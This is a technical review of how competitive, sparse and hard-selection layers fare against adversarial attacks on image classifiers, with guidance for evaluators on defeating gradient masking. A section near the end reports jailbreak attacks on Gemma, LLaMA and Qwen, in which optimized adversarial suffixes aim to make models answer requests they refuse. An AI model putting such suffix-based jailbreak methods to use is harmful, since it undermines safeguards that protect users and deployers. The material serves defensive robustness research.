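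Tramèr and colleagues also suspected that the jumps can create adversarial examples, in addition to those k-WTA hides. In a region where a smooth network would be confidently right, a large enough jump in the logits may cause errors on a small pocket of inputs.

### The linear theory of keeping a few coefficients

Hard selection has a respectable argument in its favor, based on the margin rather than gradients. Marzi, Gopalakrishnan, Madhow and Pedarsani developed it for linear classifiers in 2018. Their front end represents an image of N numbers in an orthogonal basis, keeps the K largest coefficients, and reconstructs the image from them. They found that this reduces the effect of an l-infinity attack to roughly K/N of its original size.

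Suppose the clean image x really is a combination of K elements, which form the set S. Let P_S be the projection onto these elements, w the classifier's weights and e the attacker's perturbation. As long as the attack doesn't change which elements the front end keeps, the score becomes

$$w \cdot P_S(x + e) = w \cdot x + (P_S w)\cdot e$$

The clean score is unchanged, but the attacker can now lower it by at most ε‖P_S w‖₁ instead of ε‖w‖₁. The distance to the boundary therefore grows by a factor of ‖w‖₁/‖P_S w‖₁, by the margin formula for a linear classifier.

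With N = 784, K = 15, random weights of +1 or −1, and elements that each evenly cover a separate block of 16 pixels, an attacker can shift the score by 784ε if there is no front end. With the front end, an attacker who ignores it and uses the signs of w shifts the score by about 15ε, which is the K/N result. An attacker who knows which elements survive uses the signs of P_S w and shifts it by about 47ε, or 6% of the shift without the front end. If each element spread over the whole image, the informed attacker would reach about 11%, so elements confined to small patches protect the classifier better.

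The gain depends on S varying from image to image. If every image used the same 15 elements, the designer could replace w with P_S w once and drop the front end.

The argument also depends on S staying the same under attack, so it has the same weakness as k-WTA. When the 15th and 16th largest coefficients are nearly equal, a tiny perturbation swaps them, and the score jumps by the size of the coefficient times the difference between the two elements' contributions. The theory applies to images with a clear gap between the coefficients that are kept and those that are dropped. Photographs have many medium-sized coefficients, so they are much less certain to have such a gap than images of digits.

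### A front end with signs instead of values

A later paper co-written by Madhow, *Sparse Coding Frontend for Robust Neural Networks* (Bakiskan, Cekic and colleagues, 2021), places a front end before a ResNet-32 classifier for CIFAR-10. The front end cuts the image into overlapping patches of 4 by 4 pixels, each with 48 numbers. It uses a dictionary of 500 elements, learned by sparse coding from clean images without labels, but doesn't solve for a sparse code. It takes the inner product of each patch with each element and then applies three hard operations.

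1. For each patch, it keeps the T = 15 coefficients with the largest absolute values and sets the other 485 to zero.
2. It removes any survivor whose absolute value is below 3ε‖d‖₁, where d is the dictionary element.
3. It replaces each remaining coefficient by its sign, multiplied by ‖d‖₁.

A small convolutional network called the decoder converts the result into an output the same size as the image and passes it to the classifier. Bakiskan and colleagues trained the decoder and classifier together on clean images only.

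An l-infinity perturbation of size ε can change the coefficient of d by at most ε‖d‖₁, and the threshold is set at three times that amount. A coefficient whose magnitude is above 4ε‖d‖₁ therefore stays above the threshold under any attack, and one below 2ε‖d‖₁ stays below it. The attacker also can't turn a plus into a minus. For an element spread evenly over the 48 numbers, ‖d‖₁ is about 6.9, so with a budget of 8/255 the threshold is about 0.65 and the vulnerable band runs from 0.43 to 0.87. Taking the sign removes the changes that a perturbation could still make to the surviving coefficients in the linear theory.

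The attacker can still push coefficients in the vulnerable band on or off, or change which 15 are kept. Changing which are kept can remove even a coefficient far above the threshold if enough others overtake it. The construction does not limit how much the decoder and classifier react to such switches, so the margin of the whole network has to be measured.

| CIFAR-10 (2021) | Clean | l-infinity, 8/255 | l2, 0.6 | l1, 30 |
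|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 92.66% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial training | 79.41% | 43.27% | 52.09% | 19.98% |
| Front end, T = 15 | 85.45% | 37.33% | 60.47% | 47.13% |

The front end is about six points more accurate on clean images than the adversarially trained network and about six points less robust to l-infinity attacks at 8/255. It is more robust under the other two norms. But the adversarially trained network was trained only on l-infinity perturbations, and such networks usually resist other kinds less well. Bakiskan and colleagues argue that their own network resists different kinds of attack because every attack, whatever its norm, has to flip entries of the same code.

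### Restarts and convergence

Bakiskan and colleagues knew that earlier preprocessing defenses had been broken, so they worked to make their attack strong. When computing gradients, they replaced the threshold with a smooth approximation and let gradients flow through the largest 2T coefficients, so that coefficients that narrowly missed selection also guided the search. They checked that a large enough perturbation budget reduces accuracy to zero, and they varied the attack's settings at a budget of 8/255. A restart is another run of PGD from a different random point within the budget.

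| Coefficients kept (T) | 40 steps, 10 restarts | 1,000 smaller steps, 1 restart | 40 steps, 100 restarts | 40 steps, 100 restarts, gradient through 2T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.79% | 59.91% | 34.89% | 37.83% |
| 5 | 47.11% | 60.37% | 36.66% | 32.83% |
| 15 | 46.89% | 57.13% | 38.43% | 37.33% |
| 20 | 40.96% | 51.39% | 32.63% | 37.25% |

At T = 1, going from 10 to 100 restarts lowers accuracy from 44.79% to 34.89%. At T = 15, it lowers accuracy by 8.5 points. The 90 extra restarts broke about a tenth of all test images, so single runs don't reliably find adversarial perturbations, and the attack had not converged at 10 restarts. No row shows that it had converged at 100. A thousand restarts would probably lower accuracy further, but the table doesn't show by how much.

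In the second column, one run of 1,000 steps uses more computation than 10 runs of 40 steps but is more than 10 points less effective. The starting point matters more than the number of steps, which is typical of a loss surface broken into plateaus. In the last two columns, passing gradients through more coefficients strengthens the attack at T = 5 but weakens it at T = 1 and T = 20. The two attacks probably succeed on partly different images, so counting an image as lost when either one breaks it, as AutoAttack does with its four attacks, would give an accuracy below 37.33% at T = 15.

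One of Bakiskan and colleagues' checks was closely related to the attack that broke k-WTA. They averaged the gradient over 40 points within one step size of the current image, and accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point. This is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems. In the linear classifier with the fine ripple, a single gradient for the first input is typically off by about 7, while the true weight is 0.5. Averaging 40 gradients reduces the error to about 1.1, still twice the weight, and averaging 20,000 reduces it to about 0.05. Bakiskan and colleagues also sampled a much smaller neighborhood than Tramèr and colleagues did. To save computing time, they ran this check with only 20 steps and a single restart, on a network where restarts mattered most.

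The gradient-free tests also have problems. A decision-based attack, which uses only the predicted class, needed perturbations with an average l2 length of 3.04 to fool the front end and 0.88 to fool the adversarially trained network. But the l-infinity attack at 8/255, whose perturbations never exceed an l2 length of 1.74, fooled the front end on more than half of the images it had classified correctly. It fooled the adversarially trained network on a smaller share of its correctly classified images. The decision-based attack therefore very likely overestimated the distance from many images to the front end's decision boundary. Another attack, which estimates the gradient by changing one pixel at a time, succeeded on 7 of 100 images. Bakiskan and colleagues concede that this is weak evidence of security, since changing a single pixel hardly ever moves a coefficient across the threshold.

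Still, an important difference from k-WTA is that the designers' own attack here is adaptive and puts robust accuracy below that of adversarial training. Some of the 37.33% may well reflect a real margin, because the threshold makes most coefficients immune to any perturbation within the budget. It is not known how much of it would survive an attack with heavy smoothing.

### Local winner-take-all with random winners

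A milder form of hard selection divides a layer into small blocks and lets one unit win in each. Xiao and colleagues found this local version (LWTA) less robust than k-WTA in their tests, which is not much of a recommendation given what happened to k-WTA. Panousis, Chatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Local Competition and Stochasticity for Adversarial Robustness in Deep Learning*, changed how a block picks its winner. Each block draws one at random, with probabilities that depend on the activations h:

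$$P(\text{unit } u \text{ wins}) = \frac{e^{h_u}}{\sum_v e^{h_v}}$$

The winning unit in each block passes on its activation, and the others output zero. With activations of 1 and 0.5, the block outputs (1, 0) on about 62% of runs and (0, 0.5) on the rest. A second random mechanism switches off some of the network's connections, or whole blocks in convolutional layers. The network averages the logits from five runs to make a prediction.

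A network of this kind with ordinary training classified 86.9% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, and its accuracy was still 81.4% under 200 steps of PGD with a budget of 0.031. A ReLU network's accuracy fell to 7.0%. The same table lists 47% for the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. If these figures reflect true robustness, a network that never saw an adversarial example is far more robust than one trained on them, so the attack needs close examination.

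Panousis and colleagues tested the effect of competition separately from that of randomness. On MNIST, they trained a network in which the largest activation in each block always wins, with and without the random connections. All attacks used PGD with a budget of 0.3.

| PGD accuracy on MNIST (2021) | Softmax output | Logistic output | Ensemble of logistic outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 8.2% | 9.3% | 38.2% |
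| Fixed winners | 30.2% | 38.8% | 30.3% |
| Fixed winners, random connections | 89.0% | 89.4% | 86.0% |
| Random winners | 90.0% | 85.6% | 60.3% |
| Random winners, random connections | 93.5% | 90.1% | 88.9% |

Competition alone raises accuracy by 22 and 30 points in two cases and lowers it by 8 points in the third. Making either the winners or the connections random brings most networks to between 85% and 94%, with little difference between the two. The robustness in this experiment therefore comes mostly from random sampling, and competition contributes less, and less reliably. The paper reports no fixed-winner version for CIFAR-10.

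Randomness is also a classic way to mask a gradient. Panousis and colleagues plot the logits of a network under attack and see small, inconsistent changes from step to step, which they attribute to different parts of the network being active each time. They present the attacker's inability to exploit gradient information as a strength. In the main text, they don't mention averaging the gradient over several draws, which was the established remedy by then. They also found larger margins with a version of DeepFool, but DeepFool follows the gradient too, so a masked gradient can make it overestimate the distance to the boundary.

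In December of that year, *Stochastic Local Winner-Takes-All Networks Enable Profound Adversarial Robustness* (Panousis, Chatzis and Theodoridis, 2021) dropped the random connections, combined randomly chosen winners with adversarial training, and used stronger attacks. The network was a 34-layer wide residual network for CIFAR-10, and the perturbation budget was 8/255.

| Widest network on CIFAR-10 (2021) | ReLU | Random winners |
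|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 85.41% | 92.26% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 55.78% | 84.30% |
| AutoAttack | – | 82.60% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy loss, gradient averaged over 20 draws | – | 82.55% |
| Auto-PGD, logit-difference loss, gradient averaged over 20 draws | – | 79.00% |

Panousis and colleagues used AutoAttack to check for obfuscated gradients, and they describe the further drop under averaging as negligible. The best competitor in their AutoAttack comparison, which used extra training data, reached 65.88%.

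The averaged attack suits this layer, and suits it better than it would k-WTA. Small changes in the activations change the probabilities smoothly, so the block's average output, (0.62, 0.19) in the example, has no jumps, and enough draws would give a good gradient. But 20 draws reduce the random error of a single gradient by a factor of only about 4.5, and the network draws a winner for every block at every position of every layer. Averaging at a single point can also be insufficient. Eustratiadis and colleagues attacked four noise-based defenses whose designers had all tested them with averaged gradients. Smoothing over neighboring images lowered the accuracy of one, WCA, from 58.6% to 37.6% under a 100-step attack. They didn't test the random-winner networks.

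The clean accuracy is also suspicious. The ReLU network loses clean accuracy under adversarial training, as is usual, but the random-winner network has 92.26%, close to what ordinary training gives. This could be a real advance, or the network's internal randomness could have kept the training attack from finding bad perturbations, so that the network trained on nearly harmless ones. Training on nearly harmless perturbations is also how k-WTA made adversarial training ineffective.

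None of the December experiments compares random winners with fixed winners, or with a ReLU network that has an equal amount of noise, so they can't show how much of the robustness comes from competition and how much from randomness. The MNIST ablation is the only direct evidence, and it points to randomness. Only the networks' designers have attacked them, and their averaged attack lowered accuracy most when it used the loss that Croce and Hein designed to resist masking. An attack with several hundred random draws per step would show whether accuracy can fall much below 79.00%.

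## Sparse coding front ends under attack

The earliest robustness claims for sparse coding front ends were based on tests with adversarial examples made for other networks. A sparse code takes many recurrent updates to compute, and designers thought it would be hard to backpropagate a gradient through them. Between 2018 and 2022, attackers learned more about the layer, and its apparent robustness shrank.

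### Adversarial examples made on another network

Springer, Strauss and colleagues (2018), in *Classifiers Based on Deep Sparse Coding Architectures are Robust to Deep Learning Transferable Examples*, used a stack of LCA layers to recognize photographs of the actress Halle Berry. Each layer reconstructs the one below, and feedback pulls the lower layer toward that reconstruction. The network had learned from faces paired with images of the printed names, and one of the 512 units in its top layer responded strongly to Berry. A threshold on that unit alone classified nearly 85% of the test photographs correctly. The full classifier was linear and used all 512 units.

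Springer and colleagues used repeated FGSM steps against DenseNet121, an ordinary convolutional network, to alter 150 photographs, half of them of Berry. DenseNet121's accuracy fell to zero. The changes also fooled four other convolutional networks much more often than adding random noise with the same mean and standard deviation did, but they hardly affected the sparse coding network's accuracy.

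They also measured how far the altered photographs moved the activity in each network's last hidden layer, relative to that layer's normal variation. The activity moved by 0.05 in the sparse network, 0.44 in ResNet50 and 0.68 in MobileNetV2. But it moved by only 0.08 in InceptionV3, which still lost accuracy, and random noise moved it just as far in MobileNetV2 while reducing accuracy less. A small movement is therefore a poor sign of robustness, which depends on whether the activity moves toward the decision boundary.

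All five convolutional networks had started from weights trained on ImageNet, so they probably shared many features, and an example made for one had a good chance of fooling the rest. The sparse network had not started from those weights, so its immunity to these examples is little evidence of robustness. Two linear classifiers illustrate this. One computes x₁ + x₂ − 0.5, the other computes x₁ − x₂, and both choose the first class when the score is positive. At the image (0.75, 0.25), both scores are 0.5 and both boundaries are at an l-infinity distance of 0.25. An attack on the first classifier lowers both inputs by 0.25, which reduces its score to zero but leaves the second classifier's score at 0.5. The second classifier resists every example made this way, but an attacker who knows its weights can still reach its boundary with a perturbation of 0.25.

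Springer and colleagues had evidence of this for their own network. They considered the gradient hard to observe, so instead of attempting a direct gradient attack they estimated the gradient roughly by changing one pixel at a time and recording the effect on the output. Each estimate for a 64-by-64-pixel photograph takes more than 4,000 runs of the recurrent network. They report that adversarial examples built from these estimates "prove effective" against the network, but give no accuracy. They claim robustness only to transferred examples.

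### Filtering images before an ordinary classifier

A sparse coding front end can also act as a filter by reconstructing the image from its code and passing the reconstruction to an existing classifier. Kim, Yarnall and colleagues (2019) tried this on CIFAR-10 in *A Neuromorphic Sparse Coding Defense to Adversarial Images*, against an attack that changes only one or three pixels. The attack uses no gradients. It repeatedly generates new candidate changes from earlier ones and keeps those that work best, judged by the classifier's outputs.

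Kim and colleagues computed the codes with a conventional solver, with LCA in ordinary software, and with LCA on Intel's Loihi chip, whose units communicate by spikes as neurons do. They compared all three with blurring and JPEG compression. They tested each network on 1,000 images it had classified correctly before the attack. The table gives each method's gain in accuracy at its best setting.

| Filtering attacked CIFAR-10 images (2019) | ResNet, one pixel | ResNet, three pixels | LeNet, one pixel | DenseNet, one pixel |
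|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under attack, no filter | 67.5% | 27.6% | 41.0% | 74.3% |
| Gaussian blur | +19.0 | +51.3 | +34.1 | +8.5 |
| JPEG compression | +9.2 | +43.1 | +13.8 | +5.4 |
| Sparse coding, conventional solver | +14.6 | +44.8 | +36.7 | +8.3 |
| LCA in software | +15.7 | +45.2 | +17.6 | +9.4 |
| LCA on the Loihi chip | +8.7 | +39.3 | +34.3 | – |

Blurring beat software LCA in three of the four columns, and LCA led in the fourth by less than a point. Kim and colleagues prefer sparse coding because its accuracy gain hardly depended on λ, even as the share of active units fell from about 25% to 3%, whereas blurring needed the right radius. Sparse coding also distorted the image less for each point of accuracy gained. However, they measured distortion against the attacked image, so a filter that removes the attacker's pixel scores worse on distortion than one that reproduces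 it.

The attack targeted only the classifier. It needs outputs but no gradients, so Kim and colleagues could have run it on the filter and classifier together, though that would have taken more computation. They left out gradient attacks because these often made CIFAR-10 images unrecognizable. But PGD at 8/255, already a standard test by then, changes images far too little to make them unrecognizable.

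Sun, Tsai and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Defense by Stratified Convolutional Sparse Coding*, retrained the classifier on the reconstructions. They kept the dictionary small, typically 64 filters, because a larger one tends to learn fine detail and can then reconstruct the perturbation along with the image. A small dictionary represents varied images poorly, so they divided the training images into four groups for CIFAR-10 and ten for ImageNet, and learned a dictionary for each group. At test time, a separate denoising network helps assign the new image to a group.

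In most of their attacks, the attacker did not know about the layer. The perturbations had an l2 norm about 4% of the image's on CIFAR-10 and 6% on ImageNet. In the last row, the attacker uses Athalye and colleagues' method of computing gradients through a substitute for the layer, with an l-infinity budget of 0.031.

| Accuracy (2018) | CIFAR-10, no defense | CIFAR-10, sparse layer | ImageNet, no defense | ImageNet, sparse layer |
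|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 93.0% | 90.1% | 76.1% | 72.1% |
| FGSM | 65.2% | 87.2% | 10.7% | 69.3% |
| Iterative FGSM | 18.0% | 88.0% | 1.2% | 67.8% |
| DeepFool | 17.6% | 88.9% | 1.0% | 68.5% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 9.4% | 89.0% | 1.9% | 67.7% |
| White-box, substitute gradient | – | 42% | – | 1% |

On ImageNet, accuracy with Sun and colleagues' layer falls from nearly 70% to 1% once the attack accounts for the layer. A budget of 0.031 limits the perturbation's l2 norm to about 6% of a mid-gray image's, so the last attacker's budget wasn't much larger than the others'. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the defense is highly susceptible to white-box attacks. They attribute its success against gradient attacks to gradient obfuscation and to smooth filters that remove high-frequency perturbations.

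The 42% on CIFAR-10 is higher, but the paper notes that this defense proposes adding adversarial training, and it is unclear whether the figure includes it. Adversarial training alone kept 47% accuracy at the same budget in Athalye and colleagues' tests, so if the 42% does include it, the sparse layer added no visible robustness.

### Gradients through the recurrence

An attacker can get an exact gradient from a recurrent sparse coding layer. In software, LCA is a loop that repeats

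$$u^{(t+1)} = u^{(t)} + h\left(b - (G - I)\,a^{(t)} - u^{(t)}\right)$$

where u holds the units' internal states, a their thresholded outputs and b their drives. G contains the overlaps between dictionary elements, with ones on its diagonal, and h is the step size. Every operation in the loop is an addition, a multiplication or a threshold whose slope is 0 or 1. Standard software can therefore apply the chain rule backward through all the updates, as it does through the layers of a deep network. The price is memory, because the software has to store every intermediate state.

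An attacker may be tempted to save memory by going back only a few updates. Suppose the set of active units stays the same and the gradient passes through the last N updates. The attack then estimates that a small change db in the drives alters the active outputs by

$$\left(I - (I - hG)^N\right) G^{-1}\, db$$

with G restricted to the active units. The exact answer for a settled network is G⁻¹db, so the estimate improves as N grows, but at different speeds in different directions. Take the two elements that overlap by 0.6, with both units active and h = 0.1:

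| Updates the gradient passes through | Estimated effect on a₁ − a₂ of a unit change in b₁ − b₂ | Estimated effect on a₁ + a₂ of a unit change in b₁ + b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.84 | 0.52 |
| 100 | 2.46 | 0.63 |
| Settled network | 2.50 | 0.63 |

The code is four times as sensitive to the difference between the drives as to their sum. The ratio estimated from the gradient is 1.6 after ten updates and 1 after one update. The perturbation directions that competition amplifies most also take the most updates to show up in the gradient. An attack that stops the recurrence early therefore puts too little of its budget into them, and the layer looks more robust than it is.

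An attacker who ignores the layer loses more of the perturbation. While the active set stays the same, a front end that outputs a reconstruction projects any change in the image onto the active elements and discards the rest. In Seung's example digit, a perturbation that is random relative to the active elements keeps about 39% of its length, while one built from those elements keeps all of it. Perturbations computed on another network are not random, but there is no particular reason for them to line up with the active elements, so the projection removes a good part of them.

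### LCANets

Kim and colleagues had suggested that a classifier should work from the sparse features instead of from an image reconstructed from them. Teti, Migliori, Moore and Kenyon, who had also co-written the Springer and Kim papers, built such networks in *LCANets* (2022). An LCA layer replaces the first convolution in a residual network and passes its code directly to the later layers.

This design lacks a safeguard that the filters had. Perturbing an image never changes its reconstruction from a fixed dictionary by more than the image itself changes, but it can change the code by more, so the later layers have to handle larger changes.

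According to Teti's slides, *LCANets* was motivated by the shortcomings of earlier networks with front ends modeled on V1. These networks had resisted attacks well, but building them required recordings from real neurons, and they left out sparseness and competition between neurons. *LCANets* compared its networks throughout with one of these earlier designs, VOneNet, and with ordinary and adversarially trained residual networks. The tasks were recognizing objects in CIFAR-10 and human actions in UCF-101 and HMDB-51, two collections of short video clips with 101 and 51 kinds of action.

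The LCANets were about as accurate as standard networks on clean data. Teti and colleagues report significantly higher accuracy for the LCANets on CIFAR-10-C, a collection of corrupted images. That fits Seung's finding that sparse codes tolerate random noise well.

The query-based attack used video clips from UCF-101. It estimates the gradient from the network's outputs alone, and saves queries by assuming that neighboring pixels have similar gradients and that the gradient changes little between steps. Teti describes the LCANet as competitive under this attack, in a comparison that included VOneNet and an adversarially trained ResNet-50. A video clip contains far more values than a small photograph, so the attacker has a much larger gradient to estimate, and a weak attack result may come from too few queries.

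PGD with full knowledge of the layer gave a different result on the same videos, and Teti and colleagues conclude that sparse coding layers are "not very robust to white-box attacks", contrary to earlier hypotheses. This conclusion needs less scrutiny than a claim of robustness would, because anyone can check that the network misclassifies the adversarial examples, whereas an attack may fail only because it is a bad attack.

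The gradient attack also did more damage than the gradient-free one, whereas in the k-winners-take-all network the gradient-free attack did more. The recurrence therefore had not hidden the gradient from attacks that followed it, and had made attacks look weak only when they bypassed the recurrence.

Teti and colleagues describe these as the first adversarial attacks with full knowledge of a sparse coding layer in a convolutional network. The claim is hard to accept as it stands:

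- Paiton and colleagues appear to have followed the gradient through an LCA layer in 2020, though in fully connected networks. Teti's slides nevertheless list their paper among those whose attacks knew little or nothing of the sparse layer.
- Cazenavette and colleagues backpropagated FGSM through every iteration of their convolutional deep pursuit networks in 2021.
- Bakiskan and colleagues attacked their front end in the same year with full knowledge of it, although it selects coefficients by rank and does not solve for a sparse code.
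- *Robust Adversarial Learning via Sparsifying Front Ends* (2018) tried six white-box attacks, including PGD with restarts, on a front end that enforces sparsity. At a sparsity level of 3.5%, accuracy under one of them, an iterated locally linear attack, rose from 7.4% to 74.4%. In the worst case it was 61.0%.

LCANets added a full PGD attack on a competitive layer inside a deep network for a realistic task, run by researchers who had reason to hope the attack would fail. *LCANets++* (Dibbo, Moore and colleagues, 2023) later stacked several LCA layers for audio classification.

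### LCA layers with adversarial training

Teti and colleagues also proposed combining the LCA layer with adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, they compared adversarially trained ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 networks with and without an LCA front end. They report that the front end significantly increased robustness to both corruptions and attacks.

The LCANet result with adversarial training is more promising than the one without it, because PGD examples push the decision boundary away from the training images and the front end might help the network use those examples. The result could still be misleading if the training attack can't find damaging perturbations through the recurrence, which is how adversarial training failed for k-winners-take-all networks. That failure is less likely here because white-box PGD broke the LCANet without adversarial training, so it seems able to find such perturbations.

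Even if the gain is real, competition may not be its cause. As in Paiton and colleagues' experiment, the gain could also come from learning the dictionary without labels or from the sparseness of the code.

The control is again a network with the same dictionary and a threshold but no lateral connections, this time trained adversarially. Using the same λ for both networks would make the comparison unfair, because thresholding alone leaves more units active. In the two-element example, competition silences the second unit at λ = 0.1, but thresholding alone needs λ = 0.6, which lowers the first response from 0.9 to 0.4. The control's threshold should therefore be raised until about as many units are active as in the LCA layer, and its later layers should be trained from scratch to adapt to the weaker responses.

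If this network matched the one with competition under the same strong attack, the dictionary or the sparseness would account for the gain, and the designer could drop the recurrence and the computation it requires. If it did clearly worse, competition would account for some of the gain. Another version could use the same dictionary in an ordinary convolution with ReLUs, to separate the effect of learning without labels from the effect of sparseness.

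### Sparse autoencoders in language models

Researchers can now insert sparse layers into language models too. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that encodes another network's internal activity as a few active features from a large set, then reconstructs the activity from those features. Researchers mostly train sparse autoencoders to study what a language model represents. The usual design computes the code in a single pass, so its units don't inhibit one another as LCA units do. This makes it closer to the control just described than to an LCANet.

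*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) inserts pretrained sparse autoencoders into the residual stream of Gemma, LLaMA and Qwen transformers, leaving the models' own weights unchanged. The residual stream is the running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. The attacks are jailbreaks, which try to make a model answer requests it should refuse. Some optimize an adversarial suffix, a string that the attacker appends to the request.

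Over 218 attack runs, the autoencoder made the optimization 47% to 74% harder, depending on the model family. The paper also reports that strong white-box attacks produced fewer successful jailbreaks and that suffixes made on one model worked less often on another. It finds that adversarial suffixes concentrate in a set of sparse features that the models share, which would explain why the suffixes transfer.

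Autoencoders inserted in early layers protect the model most but may disturb its ordinary behavior, those in middle layers are a compromise, and those in late layers have almost no effect. Sun and colleagues found a similar trade-off in images. Raising λ made the reconstructions blurrier and lowered clean accuracy, but it narrowed the gap between clean and attacked images.

A suffix has no perturbation budget like the one for pixels, so the counterpart of a larger margin would be fewer working suffixes of a given length. A harder optimization doesn't establish that there are fewer, because an attacker who needs 74% more effort can still succeed. The reduced transfer between models has the same limits as Springer and colleagues' result on photographs. Attacks that use no gradients would be a better test. In the paper's black-box tests, the improvement depended on the evaluation protocol, so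 some of the white-box gain may come from a harder search rather than fewer working suffixes.

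## How to test whether such a layer protects the network

Gradient attacks fail on normalization, recurrence and hard selection for different reasons, so an evaluator has to fit the attack to the layer. The mathematics is mostly simple, but checking that the attack works as intended takes effort.

### Normalization: the loss and the arithmetic

Because a normalization layer can rescale the logits without changing any decision, the attack should use a loss such as the rescaled logit difference of Croce and Hein:

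$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

where z_y is the correct class's logit and z_(1) and z_(3) are the largest and third-largest logits. For logits of 5, 3 and 1, with the first class correct, the loss is −0.5, and it is still −0.5 if the network multiplies everything by 1,000. In their comparison, the plain logit difference left accuracy up to 21 points higher than this loss on some models and was never more than 5 points better.

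To check for numerical errors, the evaluator can count the gradient entries that are exactly zero and rerun the attack in 64-bit arithmetic, where the factor of 5 × 10⁻¹³¹ from the rescaled linear classifier no longer underflows. Layers that contain exponentials can also overflow. Unless the code subtracts the largest exponent first, a tilted exponential layer with a tilt of 10 and a filter match of 9 has to compute e⁹⁰, which is too large for a 32-bit floating-point number. One of the thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues broke passed its outputs through log(exp(y)). This equals y mathematically, but computing it made the gradients unstable, and removing it broke the defense.

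Some software treats the denominator as a constant when it computes gradients. In the two-unit example with drives (9, 0) and σ = 1, the true gradient of the first response is (0.01, −0.09), but with a constant denominator it becomes (0.1, 0). The gradient used by the attack then omits the second drive's suppression of the first response. A finite-difference check reveals the error. Raising the second drive to 0.01 lowers the first response from 0.9 to 0.8991, a slope of −0.09, where the software computes zero. A few such checks in random directions take very little compute.

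If all units share one denominator and the later layers have no biases, the evaluator can delete the layer and attack the rest of the network, because the adversarial examples are the same with or without the layer. In other networks, examples made without the layer are still good starting points for an attack on the whole network.

### Recurrent inhibition: differentiating the settled state

Backpropagating through every update of a recurrent layer gives the exact gradient but uses a lot of memory. If the layer has settled, there is a cheaper way. Its activity a then satisfies a = f(a, x), where f is one update and x is the input. Differentiating both sides gives

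$$da = (I - J_a)^{-1} J_x\,dx$$

with J_a and J_x the derivatives of the update with respect to the activity and the input. The attack starts from g, the gradient of the loss with respect to the settled activity. It solves v = g + J_aᵀv and multiplies the answer by J_xᵀ. Only the settled state has to stay in memory.

In the LCA example with two active elements that overlap by 0.6, suppose the loss depends on the difference between the responses, so g = (1, −1). Repeating v ← g + J_aᵀv gives 1, 1.6 and 1.96 for the first entry, which reaches 2.49 after ten passes, close to the exact value of 2.5. The iteration diverges when the overlaps are too strong, as they are with three active elements that all overlap by 0.6. The evaluator then has to solve the linear system directly.

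The fixed-point gradient is wrong if the layer stops updating before it settles. In that case, the evaluator should differentiate through every update the layer runs, since those updates define the function under attack. Computing both gradients on a few images is a useful test, because if they disagree, either the layer hasn't settled or one of the gradients contains an error.

Silent units are a separate problem because their derivative is zero. When the image equals the first element, for example, the second unit is silent because it is 0.04 below its threshold. The evaluator can treat units near the threshold as active on the backward pass only. The derivative of the second response then becomes (Φ₂ − 0.6Φ₁)/0.64, and moving the image in that direction switches the unit on.

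### Hard selection: substitutes, averages and decisions

For a layer that keeps the k largest activations, the attack can run the layer exactly and replace the selection on the backward pass with something smooth. One choice multiplies the gradient of each activation y by

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(y-\tau)/s}}$$

where τ is the smallest winning activation and s sets the softness. With τ = 1 and s = 0.05, a unit that just lost with an activation of 0.98 passes on 40% of its gradient. A very small s brings back the original problem, and a very large one treats all units alike, so the evaluator should try several values.

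A substitute may not be enough if the output jumps everywhere, as in the k-winners-take-all network. The evaluator should then average loss differences over noisy copies of the input, and keep doubling the number of copies until accuracy stops falling.

Attacks that rely only on the network's decisions don't use gradients or logits, so masking doesn't affect them. The Boundary Attack, for example, starts from an image that the network already misclassifies and takes small random steps toward the original, keeping those that leave the image misclassified. This search is slow. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a set of guidelines for testing defenses, notes that black-box attacks can need more than 100,000 queries, so a decision-based attack that stops early will overestimate the distance to the decision boundary.

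If the layer chooses its winners at random, the same guidelines recommend first attacking it with the random draw held fixed. If the attack still fails, randomness isn't the cause, and the attack itself probably has a fault.

### Warning signs

Let d(x) be the distance from an image x to its nearest adversarial example, counted as zero if the network already misclassifies x. Robust accuracy at budget ε is the share of images with d(x) > ε, so it cannot rise as the budget grows. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an l-infinity budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every image into the same uniform gray image, so robust accuracy on ten equally common classes cannot exceed 10%.

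If accuracy stays level as the perturbation budget grows, the attack usually isn't using the larger budget. With an effective attack, accuracy can stay level over a short range if few images have their decision boundary between the budgets tested, but it can't stay level up to very large budgets. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that attacks with a budget of 0.5 on MNIST had not brought a generative classifier's accuracy to zero, and they went on to break the classifier.

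If a single-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative attack with the same perturbation budget, the iterative attack must have missed adversarial examples. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) proposes that the opposite result, an iterative attack that does much better than a single-step one, is also a sign of gradient masking, since the gradient at the original image must then point in an unhelpful direction. This is weaker evidence, because curved loss surfaces produce such gaps without any masking, and the size of the gap depends on whether the single step covers the whole budget.

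**Accuracy that keeps falling with more restarts** means that the attack's success depends on its random starting points. Suppose one run has a 1% chance of finding the adversarial example for a given image. Ten runs find it about 10% of the time, a hundred runs 63% and a thousand almost always. A curve still falling at 100 restarts therefore suggests many images on which a single run rarely succeeds. Some decline is normal. The adversarially trained network in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) kept 57.2% accuracy against 100 steps without restarts and 52.9% with 1,000 restarts. The second figure comes from only 1,000 images, so its standard error is about 1.6 points.

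If a black-box attack beats a white-box attack, the white-box attack isn't making full use of its access to the network. The comparison should be image by image, because two attacks with the same average success rate may succeed on different images. A failed black-box attack is much less informative, especially if it is a transfer attack, which uses examples made on another network. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the best transfer attacks succeed less than half the time, so such attacks can't disprove a claimed robust accuracy below about 50%.

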